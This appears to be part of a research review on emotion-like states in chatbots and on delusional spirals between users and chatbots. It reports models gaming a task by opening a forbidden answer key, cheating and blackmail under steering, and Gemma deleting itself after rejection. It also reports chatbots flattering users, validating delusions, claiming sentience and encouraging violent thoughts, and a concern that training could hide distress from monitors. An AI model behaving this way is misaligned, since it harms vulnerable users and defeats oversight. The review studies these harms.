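*loss = −log σ( β × [ log π(calm)/π₀(calm) − log π(frustrated)/π₀(frustrated) ] )*

Here *σ* is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls when the calm reply becomes more likely or the frustrated reply becomes less likely. Training on calm examples alone directly does only the former, which may be why it failed.

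One training pass through 280 pairs reduced high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests. Every pair concerned a number puzzle, but the improvement carried over to ordinary requests and to the auditor's attempts to provoke fear. Only 33 of the 280 frustrated replies had scored 5 or more, so training mostly against milder frustration prevented nearly all of the extreme kind. The training did not, however, teach Gemma to recover once distressed. When the researchers gave the retrained model the start of an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated, about the same share as for the base model.

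Two follow-ups tried other methods on the same version of Gemma. In one, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained the model to behave in a conversation full of rejections as it would in one without them. Training its outputs toward calm replies almost eliminated frustration over 20 turns, but training its internal activity to match between the two kinds of conversation made frustration worse. In some runs, the prompt also gave Gemma a command it could use to delete itself. Gemma used it only in conversations where the user rejected its answers.

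*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* trained Gemma on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, written in a calm or neutral tone, and on practice in finding mistakes. It also trained a separate version to play a joyful character. The table shows the results, but the sizes of the improvements can't be compared across studies because the studies used different tests.

| Training | Effect on Gemma's frustration | Other effects |
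|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs (Soligo and colleagues) | High-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3% | No loss in mathematics, science or reasoning |
| Consistent outputs (Gautam and colleagues) | Average score on puzzles fell from 4.50 to 0.54 | Attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded 87% of the time, up from 49% |
| Calm narration with practice in finding mistakes (*Functional Welfare for AI Safety*) | Rise after rejection shrank by 1.78 points | Repaired faulty working slightly more often |
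| Neutral narration with the same practice (*Functional Welfare for AI Safety*) | Rise after rejection shrank by 1.20 points | Repaired faulty working about as often |
| Joyful character (*Functional Welfare for AI Safety*) | Rise after rejection shrank by 2.11 points | Caught 24.5% of planted errors, down from 40.5% |

Gautam and colleagues think their version of Gemma became worse at refusing because it had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Soligo and colleagues say their repair has no downsides, but they tested skills such as mathematics and emotional understanding and did not test refusals. The joyful character also missed errors, which suggests that a model that registers less trouble may be worse at noticing when something is wrong.

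### Less distress, or better hidden?

Soligo and colleagues worried that training against distressed text might remove the text without removing its cause. A model could then act on something like anger towards a user while writing politely, and observers would have lost a warning sign. They would prefer developers to change the training that produces the distress.

They ran two checks on Gemma. A model processes text in a sequence of layers, and a repair that only changed the wording might need to alter only the last few. Training the last 20 layers did not work well, while training a few near the middle worked almost as well as training all of them. They also measured how strongly each layer favoured about 1,200 emotion words. In frustrated conversations, scores for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original model and 0.5 in the repaired one.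 Both results suggest that the repair changed more than the final choice of words. But the second check measures how much the model favours emotional words, which is close to what the training discouraged, and the researchers admit they had no independent way to confirm a hidden emotion.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* looked at conduct as well as tone. After seven rejections, the original Gemma broke rules in 65% of test situations, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. The researchers then gave the original and retrained models the same transcripts to continue, so that the retrained models could not benefit from their own calmer earlier replies. Every retrained model broke fewer rules than the original, the neutral-narration model by 16 points. However, the retrained models also behaved better after conversations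 without rejections. Most of the training improved Gemma's conduct in general but did little to reduce the effect of rejection.

The same experiment gives some support to the worry about hidden causes. Detectors trained to recognise frustration and desperation in Gemma's internal activity helped predict when it would break a rule, but the judge's score for how frustrated its text sounded did not. A developer who monitored only the tone of the replies would have had little warning. It is less clear that the internal states caused the rule-breaking. Artificially strengthening the desperation signal did not make Gemma break rules more often, but the researchers strengthened it only slightly, so this is weak evidence against a causal role.

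### What post-training changes inside a model

Artificially changing Claude's emotion representations had much larger effects. Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found the 171 representations of emotion concepts, also adjusted them while the model worked. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* reports that strengthening desperation raised the rate of blackmail in one test from 22% to 72%, and the rate of cheating on tasks from 5% to 70%. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg studied other models and found that strengthening a representation of pain led them to choose harmful actions in 25% to 75% of trials, up from at most 4%. Steering the models equally strongly towards fear had no such effect. Distress and fear may therefore influence a model's behaviour quite differently.

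According to *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), Anthropic also applied the same detectors to Claude before and after post-training and found that the patterns of activity were largely preserved, with some consistent shifts. Adjusting the emotion representations in Claude's base model changed that model's preferences too, so the representations existed and affected behaviour before post-training began.

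Hollowell's *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) tested whether this holds for Gemma 2, an older model family than the one Soligo and colleagues studied. Base and instruct models of three sizes processed 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of the 171 emotions. Hollowell represented each emotion as a list of numbers, calculated by taking a model's average activity over that emotion's stories and subtracting its average over all the stories. In all six models, the main difference between emotions correlated with how pleasant people rate them, at between 0.71 and 0.78.

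Post-training changed little in this arrangement. In the largest model, the correlation with pleasantness rose from 0.72 to 0.77, and the correlation with how arousing people find each emotion fell from 0.67 to 0.58. Both changes were smaller than the 0.15 threshold Hollowell had set in advance. This supports the view that models learn to distinguish emotions in pretraining, but the correlations don't measure how often a model expresses each emotion, so a model could represent despair as before and still write despairing replies three times as often.

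Post-training changes some models more than others. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) measured how tightly examples of the same emotion cluster inside a model, on a scale from −1 to 1. Post-training raised the score from 0.044 to 0.091 in a Llama model but lowered it from 0.089 to 0.038 in a Gemma model. All four scores are low, so neither model separated the emotions cleanly on this measure.

Post-training may also connect an existing representation to behaviour. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* describes a study in which Berg and Kaiser made a model's hidden state more pleasant or unpleasant and observed the model's choices. In an OLMo model, the hidden state had almost no influence on choices before post-training and gained influence during preference training. They found no robust influence in two of the seven models, including Gemma 3, which writes the most distressed text. The amount of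 despair in a model's writing is evidently a poor guide to how much these states affect its behaviour.

### Chatbots in therapy

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) drew distress-like output from ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini by telling them they were therapy clients and asking questions that therapists ask people about their early years, relationships and failures. The models described their training as a painful upbringing. Gemini compared the people who trained it to strict parents and wrote, "I learned to fear the loss function", meaning the penalty that training lowers. Claude repeatedly declined the role and said it had no feelings to report.

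Their scores on psychiatric questionnaires could depend heavily on how the questions were presented. On a worry questionnaire, ChatGPT's slowest and most thorough setting scored the maximum of 80 when the questions came one at a time and the minimum of 16 when they came all at once. Gemini 3.0 Pro stayed near the top of the scale either way, with scores of 76 and 80. The researchers then varied the therapist's manner in 100 sessions and ended each with the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety test. A person who scores 10 or more out of 21 has at least moderate anxiety.

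| Therapist's manner | Average GAD-7 score | Sessions scoring 10 or more | Emotional themes per answer | Technical themes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 13.1 | 80% | 1.78 | 1.99 |
| Cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% | 2.39 | 2.07 |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% | 0.40 | 2.54 |
| Declined to discuss feelings | 0 | 0% | 0.27 | 2.74 |

The models named the questionnaire correctly in every session, so recognising it does not explain why their scores differed. The scores depended largely on the preceding conversation, as they did with the earlier anxiety questionnaires.

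An obvious objection is that the questions prompt the answers. A therapist who asks about a painful past expects to hear about one, and the training text contains many memoirs and case studies that show what such answers sound like. Khadangi and colleagues accept that models can draw on this material, but argue that role-play cannot explain why the same themes keep returning. The researchers never mentioned trauma or punishment first. The themes appeared in the opening answers of new chats, persisted after an explicit correction, and came up in a performance review with no therapist.

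These replies do not fully answer the objection. Many of the themes the researchers counted, such as training, evaluation and limits on what the model may say, are true of chatbots. Any informed answer about a chatbot's past would mention them, however calm it was. The table shows that the technical themes persisted whatever the therapist's manner, while most of the emotional ones disappeared when the therapist stopped inviting them. When the researchers told the models to refer to themselves as "the model" and avoid emotional language, none of the 175 answers expressed shame, but 60% still mentioned training.

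When each question was put to the model in a fresh chat, the number of themes fell over the course of the list. Those chats shared no history, so the questions themselves must have caused the fall. The question about how the model related to the people who evaluate or rely on it produced the most themes. When the earlier answers stayed in the conversation, the number of themes rose instead. This rise is better evidence of amplification than the questionnaire scores, because it depended on the conversation and not on the questions alone.

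The experiment included no base models, so it cannot separate what the chatbots learned in pretraining from what post-training added. The differences between companies do suggest that later training or product settings matter. Gemini, which also berated itself over the puzzles, gave the darkest accounts, and Claude's refusals show that a chatbot can decline the invitation.

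## Do chatbots amplify a user's fears over a long conversation?

A user's fears could build up over a long conversation much as the themes did in the therapy experiment, except that the user also changes in response to what the chatbot writes. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a feedback loop in which a user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes more convinced and says so. The chatbot then has a more suspicious conversation to continue. "Folie à deux" is the psychiatric term for two people sharing a delusion and reinforcing it in each other. Researchers call such a conversation a delusional spiral.

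Under this hypothesis, users and chatbots both contribute to the loop. People prefer information that supports what they already believe, and chatbots tend to agree with users, partly because of how companies train them. Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be stronger in people with psychosis, who often form confident beliefs on little evidence, and in isolated people, who have fewer friends to check a suspicion with.

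### A loop between two copies of one model

To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play an employee and another play a chatbot. Each conversation began with the employee saying their team had not invited them to lunch and asking whether this was deliberate. The researchers varied how paranoid the employee was and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Another copy of the model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

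In 300 conversations of ten turns, more paranoid messages from either side predicted more paranoid replies from the other, after accounting for how paranoid each speaker had already been. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to employee and 0.450 from employee to chatbot. If these figures are in points on the rating scale, a chatbot message that was one point more paranoid than expected was followed by an employee message that was about 0.37 points more paranoid.

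The coefficients show that the employee's and the chatbot's paranoia moved together, but this doesn't mean that paranoia has to grow. An extra point of paranoia in the employee's message would add about 0.17 points (0.450 × 0.374) to their next message through the chatbot's reply. Paranoia would keep rising only if each speaker also carried over much of their own paranoia from one message to the next. A calm reply should likewise make the employee's next message calmer.

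A simulated user can't show how a person would react. A model that plays a paranoid employee well should sound more paranoid after encouragement, because such characters do so in the text it learned from. The simulation is better evidence of how the chatbot responds, since GPT-4o-mini adapted its replies to the paranoia in the messages it received. Dohnány and colleagues draw the same distinction.

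### Nineteen people's chat logs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of these people came from the Human Line Project, a support group, and some had already appeared in the news. The researchers wrote 28 codes, each for something that a user or chatbot might do, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, Gemini's labels matched the researchers' labels about as closely as the researchers' labels matched each other.

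More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, although the researchers can't tell whether these messages prolonged the conversations or resulted from their length.

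The 80% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group. If the same chatbots flattered people planning a holiday just as often, sycophancy alone could not explain why these 19 people developed delusions when most users do not. The sample also can't show how common spirals are, because the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion.

### Four paths of influence

A chatbot that endorses a delusion hundreds of times may only be echoing a user who would have become deluded anyway. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish echoing from influence in the logs of 19 people from the same project. A language model classified 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

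That is an amplification ratio of about 1.9 relative to the users' own messages. The model that did the marking made many errors, but correcting for its error rates on a test sample would leave the ratio at about 2. Reply length is a bigger problem, since chatbots often answer a single line with several paragraphs, which gives them more room to endorse something. The ratio also doesn't measure who was leading whom.

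For that, the researchers fitted a statistical model with four paths of influence. A delusional message from the user can affect the chatbot's later messages and the user's own, and a delusional message from the chatbot can do the same. The model works in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a message endorses a delusion divided by the probability that it does not:

*log-odds = baseline + sum over the two paths of (strength × accumulated influence)*

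*accumulated influence = e^(−λ) × (previous accumulated influence + new delusional messages)*

Here *λ* determines how quickly influence fades. Influence falls by half every ln 2 / *λ* turns by the affected speaker, which is its half-life. The second equation also applies this fading to new messages, so their influence has already weakened by the time it first has an effect.

This timing matters for the path from user to chatbot, which has a strength of 5.68 and a *λ* of 1.51. The chatbot's baseline log-odds are −2.57, a probability of about 7%. After one delusional message from the user, they rise to −2.57 + 5.68 × e^(−1.51), or about −1.32, a probability of 21%. Without the factor of e^(−1.51), the probability would have been 96%. The path from chatbot to user has a strength of 1.25 and a *λ* of 0.86, so one delusional reply raises the user's probability from 5% to 8% (log-odds of −2.98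 to −2.45).

The table gives the same calculation for each of the four paths on its own, using average values across participants. The last column assumes that the influencing speaker has endorsed a delusion in every message for a long time.

| Path | Strength | Half-life (turns) | Baseline probability | Next message | The one after | After a long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 7% | 21% | 9% | 28% |
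| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 5% | 8% | 6% | 11% |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 7% | 17% | 14% | 81% |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 5% | 10% | 8% | 51% |

A delusional message from the user triples the chance of a delusional reply, but most of the effect is gone one reply later. The chatbot's effect on the user is smaller and fades more slowly. The chatbot's delusional messages also make its own later messages more likely to be delusional, and this effect builds up because each one arrives before the influence of the last has faded. In the actual logs, this effect added an average of 1.09 to the log-odds of a delusional message, compared with between 0.24 and 0.39 for each of the other effects. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after the user starts it.

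They also fitted a version of the model without the path from chatbot to user. This version predicted users' messages much less well, and the difference was far too large to be chance. Chatbots' messages therefore help predict what users will write next, beyond what users' own earlier messages can predict. This is the usual statistical test for influence when an experiment would be unethical, as it would be here, but it can't prove cause.

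One reason for doubt is that the statistical model includes a baseline for each person but not for each conversation. Suppose someone asks for recipes in one chat and discusses the chatbot's hidden consciousness in another. Both the user and the chatbot will endorse delusions more often in the second chat. The chatbot's last message would then help predict whether the user's next one endorses a delusion, even if the user ignored the chatbot's message, because both messages reflect the topic of the chat. The same problem could exaggerate the estimated effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

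Better evidence that a model's replies influence its later ones comes from the experiment in which Gemma expressed much less frustration after researchers removed its earlier replies, including its failed sums. Because they changed the history deliberately, differences between conversations can't explain the result, but the experiment involved puzzles rather than delusions.

If self-influence is as important as it appears from the logs, making chatbots less sycophantic would solve only part of the problem. A model learns in pretraining to continue text in a way that fits what came before, and this tendency could sustain a delusion even if nobody had rewarded the model for flattery. Mehta and colleagues therefore want developers to test whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply. The repaired version of Gemma did poorly on a similar test.

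The logs contain little direct evidence about fear. Many of the users believed that their chatbot was sentient or that they had made great discoveries, often in theories that mixed science with mysticism. One exception was a participant in the study by Moore and colleagues who believed that they were being watched and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and who died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The four paths could be stronger or weaker for frightened users, who may want the chatbot to talk them out of a belief, unlike users thrilled by a discovery.

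### Why a careful reasoner can still spiral

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue that even users who reason well can fall into delusional spirals. They describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He followed a chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

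Their argument is a mathematical model of a conversation. Applied to the neighbours, it starts with a user who thinks there is a 50% chance that the neighbours are watching, when in fact they are harmless. Each round has four steps:

1. The user says either that the neighbours are watching or that they are not, with probabilities that match the user's current belief.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
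3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports what the user just said, and may make it up.
4. The user revises the belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each alarming fact multiplies the user's odds that the neighbours are watching by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The first raises the user's belief from 50% to 60%. This makes the user more likely to voice the suspicion in the next round, so a sycophantic chatbot is more likely to supply another alarming fact. Once the user has heard twelve more alarming facts than reassuring ones, the belief is above 99%. Neither the user nor the chatbot set out to reach that conclusion, and if the first few remarks had gone the other way, the same chatbot would have led the user to the truth.

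Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. The simulated users almost never became 99% sure of the falsehood when the chatbot was impartial. They did so significantly more often when 10% of its replies were sycophantic, and half of them did when all its replies were. Chatbots that invented facts at random did less harm than those that invented facts to please the user. An earlier study estimated that leading models gave sycophantic replies 50% to 70% of the time.

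Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth helped but did not solve the problem. When the user voices suspicion, a truthful sycophant reports an alarming fact unless both available facts are reassuring. It therefore reports one 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. When the user says that the neighbours are harmless, the truthful sycophant reports an alarming fact only if both facts are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. As a result, the reported facts tend to move a mildly worried user back towards the truth, but move a user who is more than about 71% convinced of the danger further away from it. A user who starts at 50% passes that point after hearing three more alarming facts than reassuring ones.

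Warning the simulated users also helped. Far fewer became convinced of the falsehood when they knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. They could detect heavy sycophancy, but sycophancy in 10% to 50% of replies still did measurable harm. A sycophantic chatbot that told the truth was more dangerous to these users than one that made things up, probably because its bias was harder to detect. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but his spiral continued.

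This result for forewarned users is easy to overstate. Someone who reasons correctly and knows how the chatbot works should be wrong only about once in every hundred times they are 99% sure. A user who starts out 50% sure of a claim can therefore become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining risk can be small, but point out that a small share of a billion users is still a great many people.

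They also describe ideal reasoners as an upper limit on how well people could resist spiraling. That limit holds only for people who get all their evidence from the chatbot and take it seriously. A user who stubbornly ignored the chatbot would never spiral, and a user who asked a friend would have a second source of evidence. Few people start out thinking there is an even chance that they live in a false universe, and spirals are rarer in the simulations when the starting belief is lower. The model does suggest why isolation might be dangerous, because its simulated user hears only from the chatbot.

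### Continuing the story

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness, spent 300 hours over 21 days talking with ChatGPT. He came to believe that he had found a formula that could take down the internet and power a force-field vest, according to a *New York Times* investigation recounted in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

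This sounds like a thriller, and one explanation is that the chatbot is improvising from plots in its training text. In thrillers and science fiction, when an unknown amateur finds a formula that threatens the world's computers, the formula usually works and powerful people soon want it. The story is unlikely to continue with a colleague finding a mistake in the formula and the danger ending there. Each exchange makes the conversation more like this kind of fiction, which makes another twist more likely. Anthropic's researchers explained blackmail by Claude similarly, as the continuation of a dramatic story.

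The story account and sycophancy predict different things about fear. A sycophantic chatbot has little reason to invent enemies for a user who hasn't mentioned any. But thrillers need enemies, so a chatbot that is continuing one could give a user who had only been excited about mathematics a paranoid narrative, in which only the hero can see the hidden or hostile forces that explain events.

Brooks's delusion ended with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. According to Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025), Gemini could recognise the delusion because it received the whole scenario in a single message and hadn't helped to build it up gradually. This fits both the story account and the finding that a chatbot's own messages have the most lasting influence on it. But Gemini is a different model with different training, which could also explain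 the result, so a better test would give the same message to ChatGPT in a new chat.

Starting a new chat doesn't help if the user carries the story into it. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one conversation after another. The chatbot told them that the message had caused "emergent behavior". Mehta and colleagues also report that some users seemed to start with role-play or fiction and come to believe it. A user who starts a game about a conscious machine knows at first that it is a game, but the chatbot may keep writing much the same replies after the user stops seeing it as one.

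The account may also help explain why so many of these delusions were grandiose. When GPT-4 wrote plot summaries, the heroes mostly rose steadily to success, and few of the stories were about decline. At least 10 of the 19 people in the logs mainly used GPT-4o, a later model from the same company. If GPT-4o had a similar tendency, it would have been more likely to turn a conversation into a story of discovery than one of persecution. This is speculative, and the users' own hopes could have had the same effect. The account is also hard to test, because almost any escalating conversation resembles some plot.

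### When a chatbot talks people out of a belief

Conversations with chatbots can also weaken suspicious beliefs. In 2024, Costello and colleagues reported that short conversations with a chatbot had greatly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment in *Just the Facts* and tried to find out why it worked. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why, and the chatbot then argued against it.

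In the better-controlled of their two new studies, belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points among people who talked with the chatbot about an unrelated topic. Nearly a quarter of those who had leaned towards believing the theory ended up leaning against it. A single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, so most of the effect did not require a conversation.

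The other study removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. The effect did not clearly weaken when the chatbot wrote half as much, when it aimed to inform people without persuading them, or when people knew in advance that it would try to change their minds. The only change that made a large difference was telling the chatbot to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, which reduced the fall in belief from 10.9 points to 3.8.

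If chatbots reduce belief in conspiracy theories mainly by presenting facts, they should be less effective when few facts are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking with the chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on open questions and on reminders that an unanswered question does not prove a plot.

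Evidence that the effect lasted was mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, a second gunman was found near him, and people who had talked with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden. A month after the Kirk experiment, people who had talked with the chatbot did not differ significantly from the others in their beliefs about a new attack on a church, but they scored slightly lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

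Chatbots can also persuade people in the other direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and told chatbots to argue for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved on the 100-point scale.

| Chatbot | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
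|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

One participant began 49% sure that the government controls people's behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft. After standard GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, the participant was 99% sure. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and the participant's certainty fell to 10%. After such corrections, people generally believed the theory less than they had at the start. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was meant to persuade.

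Unlike the chat logs, these experiments provide causal evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned which arguments people heard. They also give some support to the claim that a truthful chatbot can mislead. When GPT-4o had to argue for a theory using only accurate information, it still raised belief in the theory by 4.6 points, often by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. However, the researchers told the chatbot which side to take, whereas a sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side and can change sides when the user does.

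The debunking results are encouraging for someone who fears a famous plot, because investigators and journalists have spent years collecting evidence about it. But nobody has investigated whether a particular user's neighbours are watching them, so a chatbot would have little to offer except caution and questions, much as in the days after the attack on Trump. Reese's team warn that asking for details can strengthen a delusion.

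The debunking chatbot in *Just the Facts* also sent each person only three messages, while Brooks talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours. It disagreed with people because researchers had told it to. Most people who bring a fear to a chatbot don't tell it to disagree, so whether it does depends largely on how its developer trained it.

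## What does training for approval or engagement do to a model?

Developers often train chatbots on people's reactions to their replies, and a frightened person may react best to a chatbot that agrees. According to the engagement account, people reward agreement and emotional intensity, and training makes a model do more of whatever people reward. A reply that confirms someone's suspicion about the neighbours is both agreeable and emotionally intense, so on this account a model trained on people's reactions will learn to reinforce such suspicions, whatever its training text contained.

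"People's reactions" can mean three things, and the argument may hold for some but not others. Companies pay raters to compare two replies, often to a message that someone else wrote. Users click thumbs up or thumbs down on replies to their own messages. Companies can also record how long people stay and how often they return, without asking their opinion.

Suppose a user writes that the neighbours are signalling with the porch light. A paid rater may prefer a reply that suggests a faulty bulb, while the user gives a thumbs-up to one that takes the signal seriously. If the faulty-bulb reply calms the user, the conversation ends early, and a company that rewards time spent would count that against the reply. But some users come back every night for reassurance, so rewarding return visits could favour either reply.

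### How far a reward can move a model

Training with rewards usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the standard form, the aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

*average reward − β × D(π‖π₀)*

Here *π₀* is the starting model, *π* is the model in training, *D* is the divergence from the pretraining loss, and *β* sets how heavily drift counts. The model that achieves the maximum gives each reply a probability that follows a simple rule:

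*new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)*

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", which means the last step is to rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation, which Soligo and colleagues used to make Gemma's responses calmer, is designed to reach the same result without a separate reward model.

Suppose 5% of a model's replies to the neighbours message would feed the user's paranoia, and these replies get a reward 2*β* higher than the calm ones. Their weight rises from 0.05 to 0.05 × e², or 0.37, while the calm replies keep a weight of 0.95. After rescaling, 0.37 / 1.32, or 28%, of the replies feed the paranoia. The table shows other starting points and rewards.

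| Share that feeds the paranoia before training | Reward 2*β* lower | Reward *β* higher | Reward 2*β* higher | Reward 4*β* higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 13% | 28% | 74% |
| 30% | 5% | 54% | 76% | 96% |

The first row shows why "whatever its training text contained" is too strong. A reward multiplies the probabilities of replies that the model learned from its training text, so a reply with zero probability stays at zero. Real models give almost every reply some tiny probability, but a reply that never comes up during training never earns a reward.

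The mirror account and the engagement account can therefore both be true of the same model. In the example, pretraining explains why the model had a 5% chance of feeding the paranoia, and the reward explains why the chance rose to 28%, an amplification ratio of 5.6 against the starting model. We can't divide the 28% into a share from the text and a share from the reward, because the two causes multiply. If the model had started with half as many paranoid replies, it would have ended at 16%, and without the reward it would have stayed at 5%.

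Rewards can also make a model's answers less fearful, as the second column shows. The formula doesn't determine which column applies to fear, and real training may not reach the ideal end point it describes. The starting model has usually also been trained on example conversations, so its 5% rate may differ from the rate in its pretraining text.

### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that raters reward agreement. The study used 15,000 pairs of replies from data Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful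 replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Even a six-point preference among raters can change a model's behaviour a lot if the penalty for drifting is light. Developers usually fit rewards so that the difference between two replies' rewards equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. If raters choose the agreeable reply 56% of the time, its reward advantage is log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. With *β* set to 0.12, that is the 2*β* advantage from the example, enough to turn 5% into 28%.

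In practice, rewards for other qualities can cancel the effect. Claude 2 was trained with a preference model, a program that scores replies and that learned partly from human choices. When Sharma and colleagues used this program to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two kinds of sycophancy became less common: agreeing with a user's wrong guess and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reward training, however, repeating the mistake about the poem became more common, and so did praising arguments that the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reward training began, so pretraining and example conversations probably contributed too.

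Counting agreement is a flawed measure because the user is often right. A model should agree with someone who writes that a smoke alarm is going off and the kitchen is full of smoke. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, judged whether each user's claim was valid before deciding whether agreement with it was a fault. It covered three collections of human choices between replies. In the Anthropic collection, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which used annotators from five countries.

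The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. Much of what looked like a preference for flattery may therefore have been a preference for correct answers, which weakens the first step of the engagement account, at least for raters. The large exception was in Chatbot Arena, where the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morals or other people, compared with 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A false suspicion about the neighbours is a claim about other people, so whether training teaches a model to reinforce it could depend on the choice of raters.

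Many developers now use language models as judges in place of some human raters, and these judges can favour agreement even if no human asked them to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with scoring instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, and comparison models with instructions that suppressed them. The emphasis raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points. But they had picked these values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

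Placing a profile of the user directly before the question produced a larger increase without further training, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. A model that has learned to predict text could do this by guessing what such a person would like to hear. Earlier training with rewards could also have taught the models to use the profile this way, so the result doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

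### What users give a thumbs-up

Users' own ratings support the engagement account more than raters' choices do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, the models found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because the chatbot had confirmed a delusion. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases.

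One group of these conversations closely resembles the neighbours case. The users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, the chatbot used phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The users often asked whether they were crazy, and their stories grew more elaborate with each confirmation.

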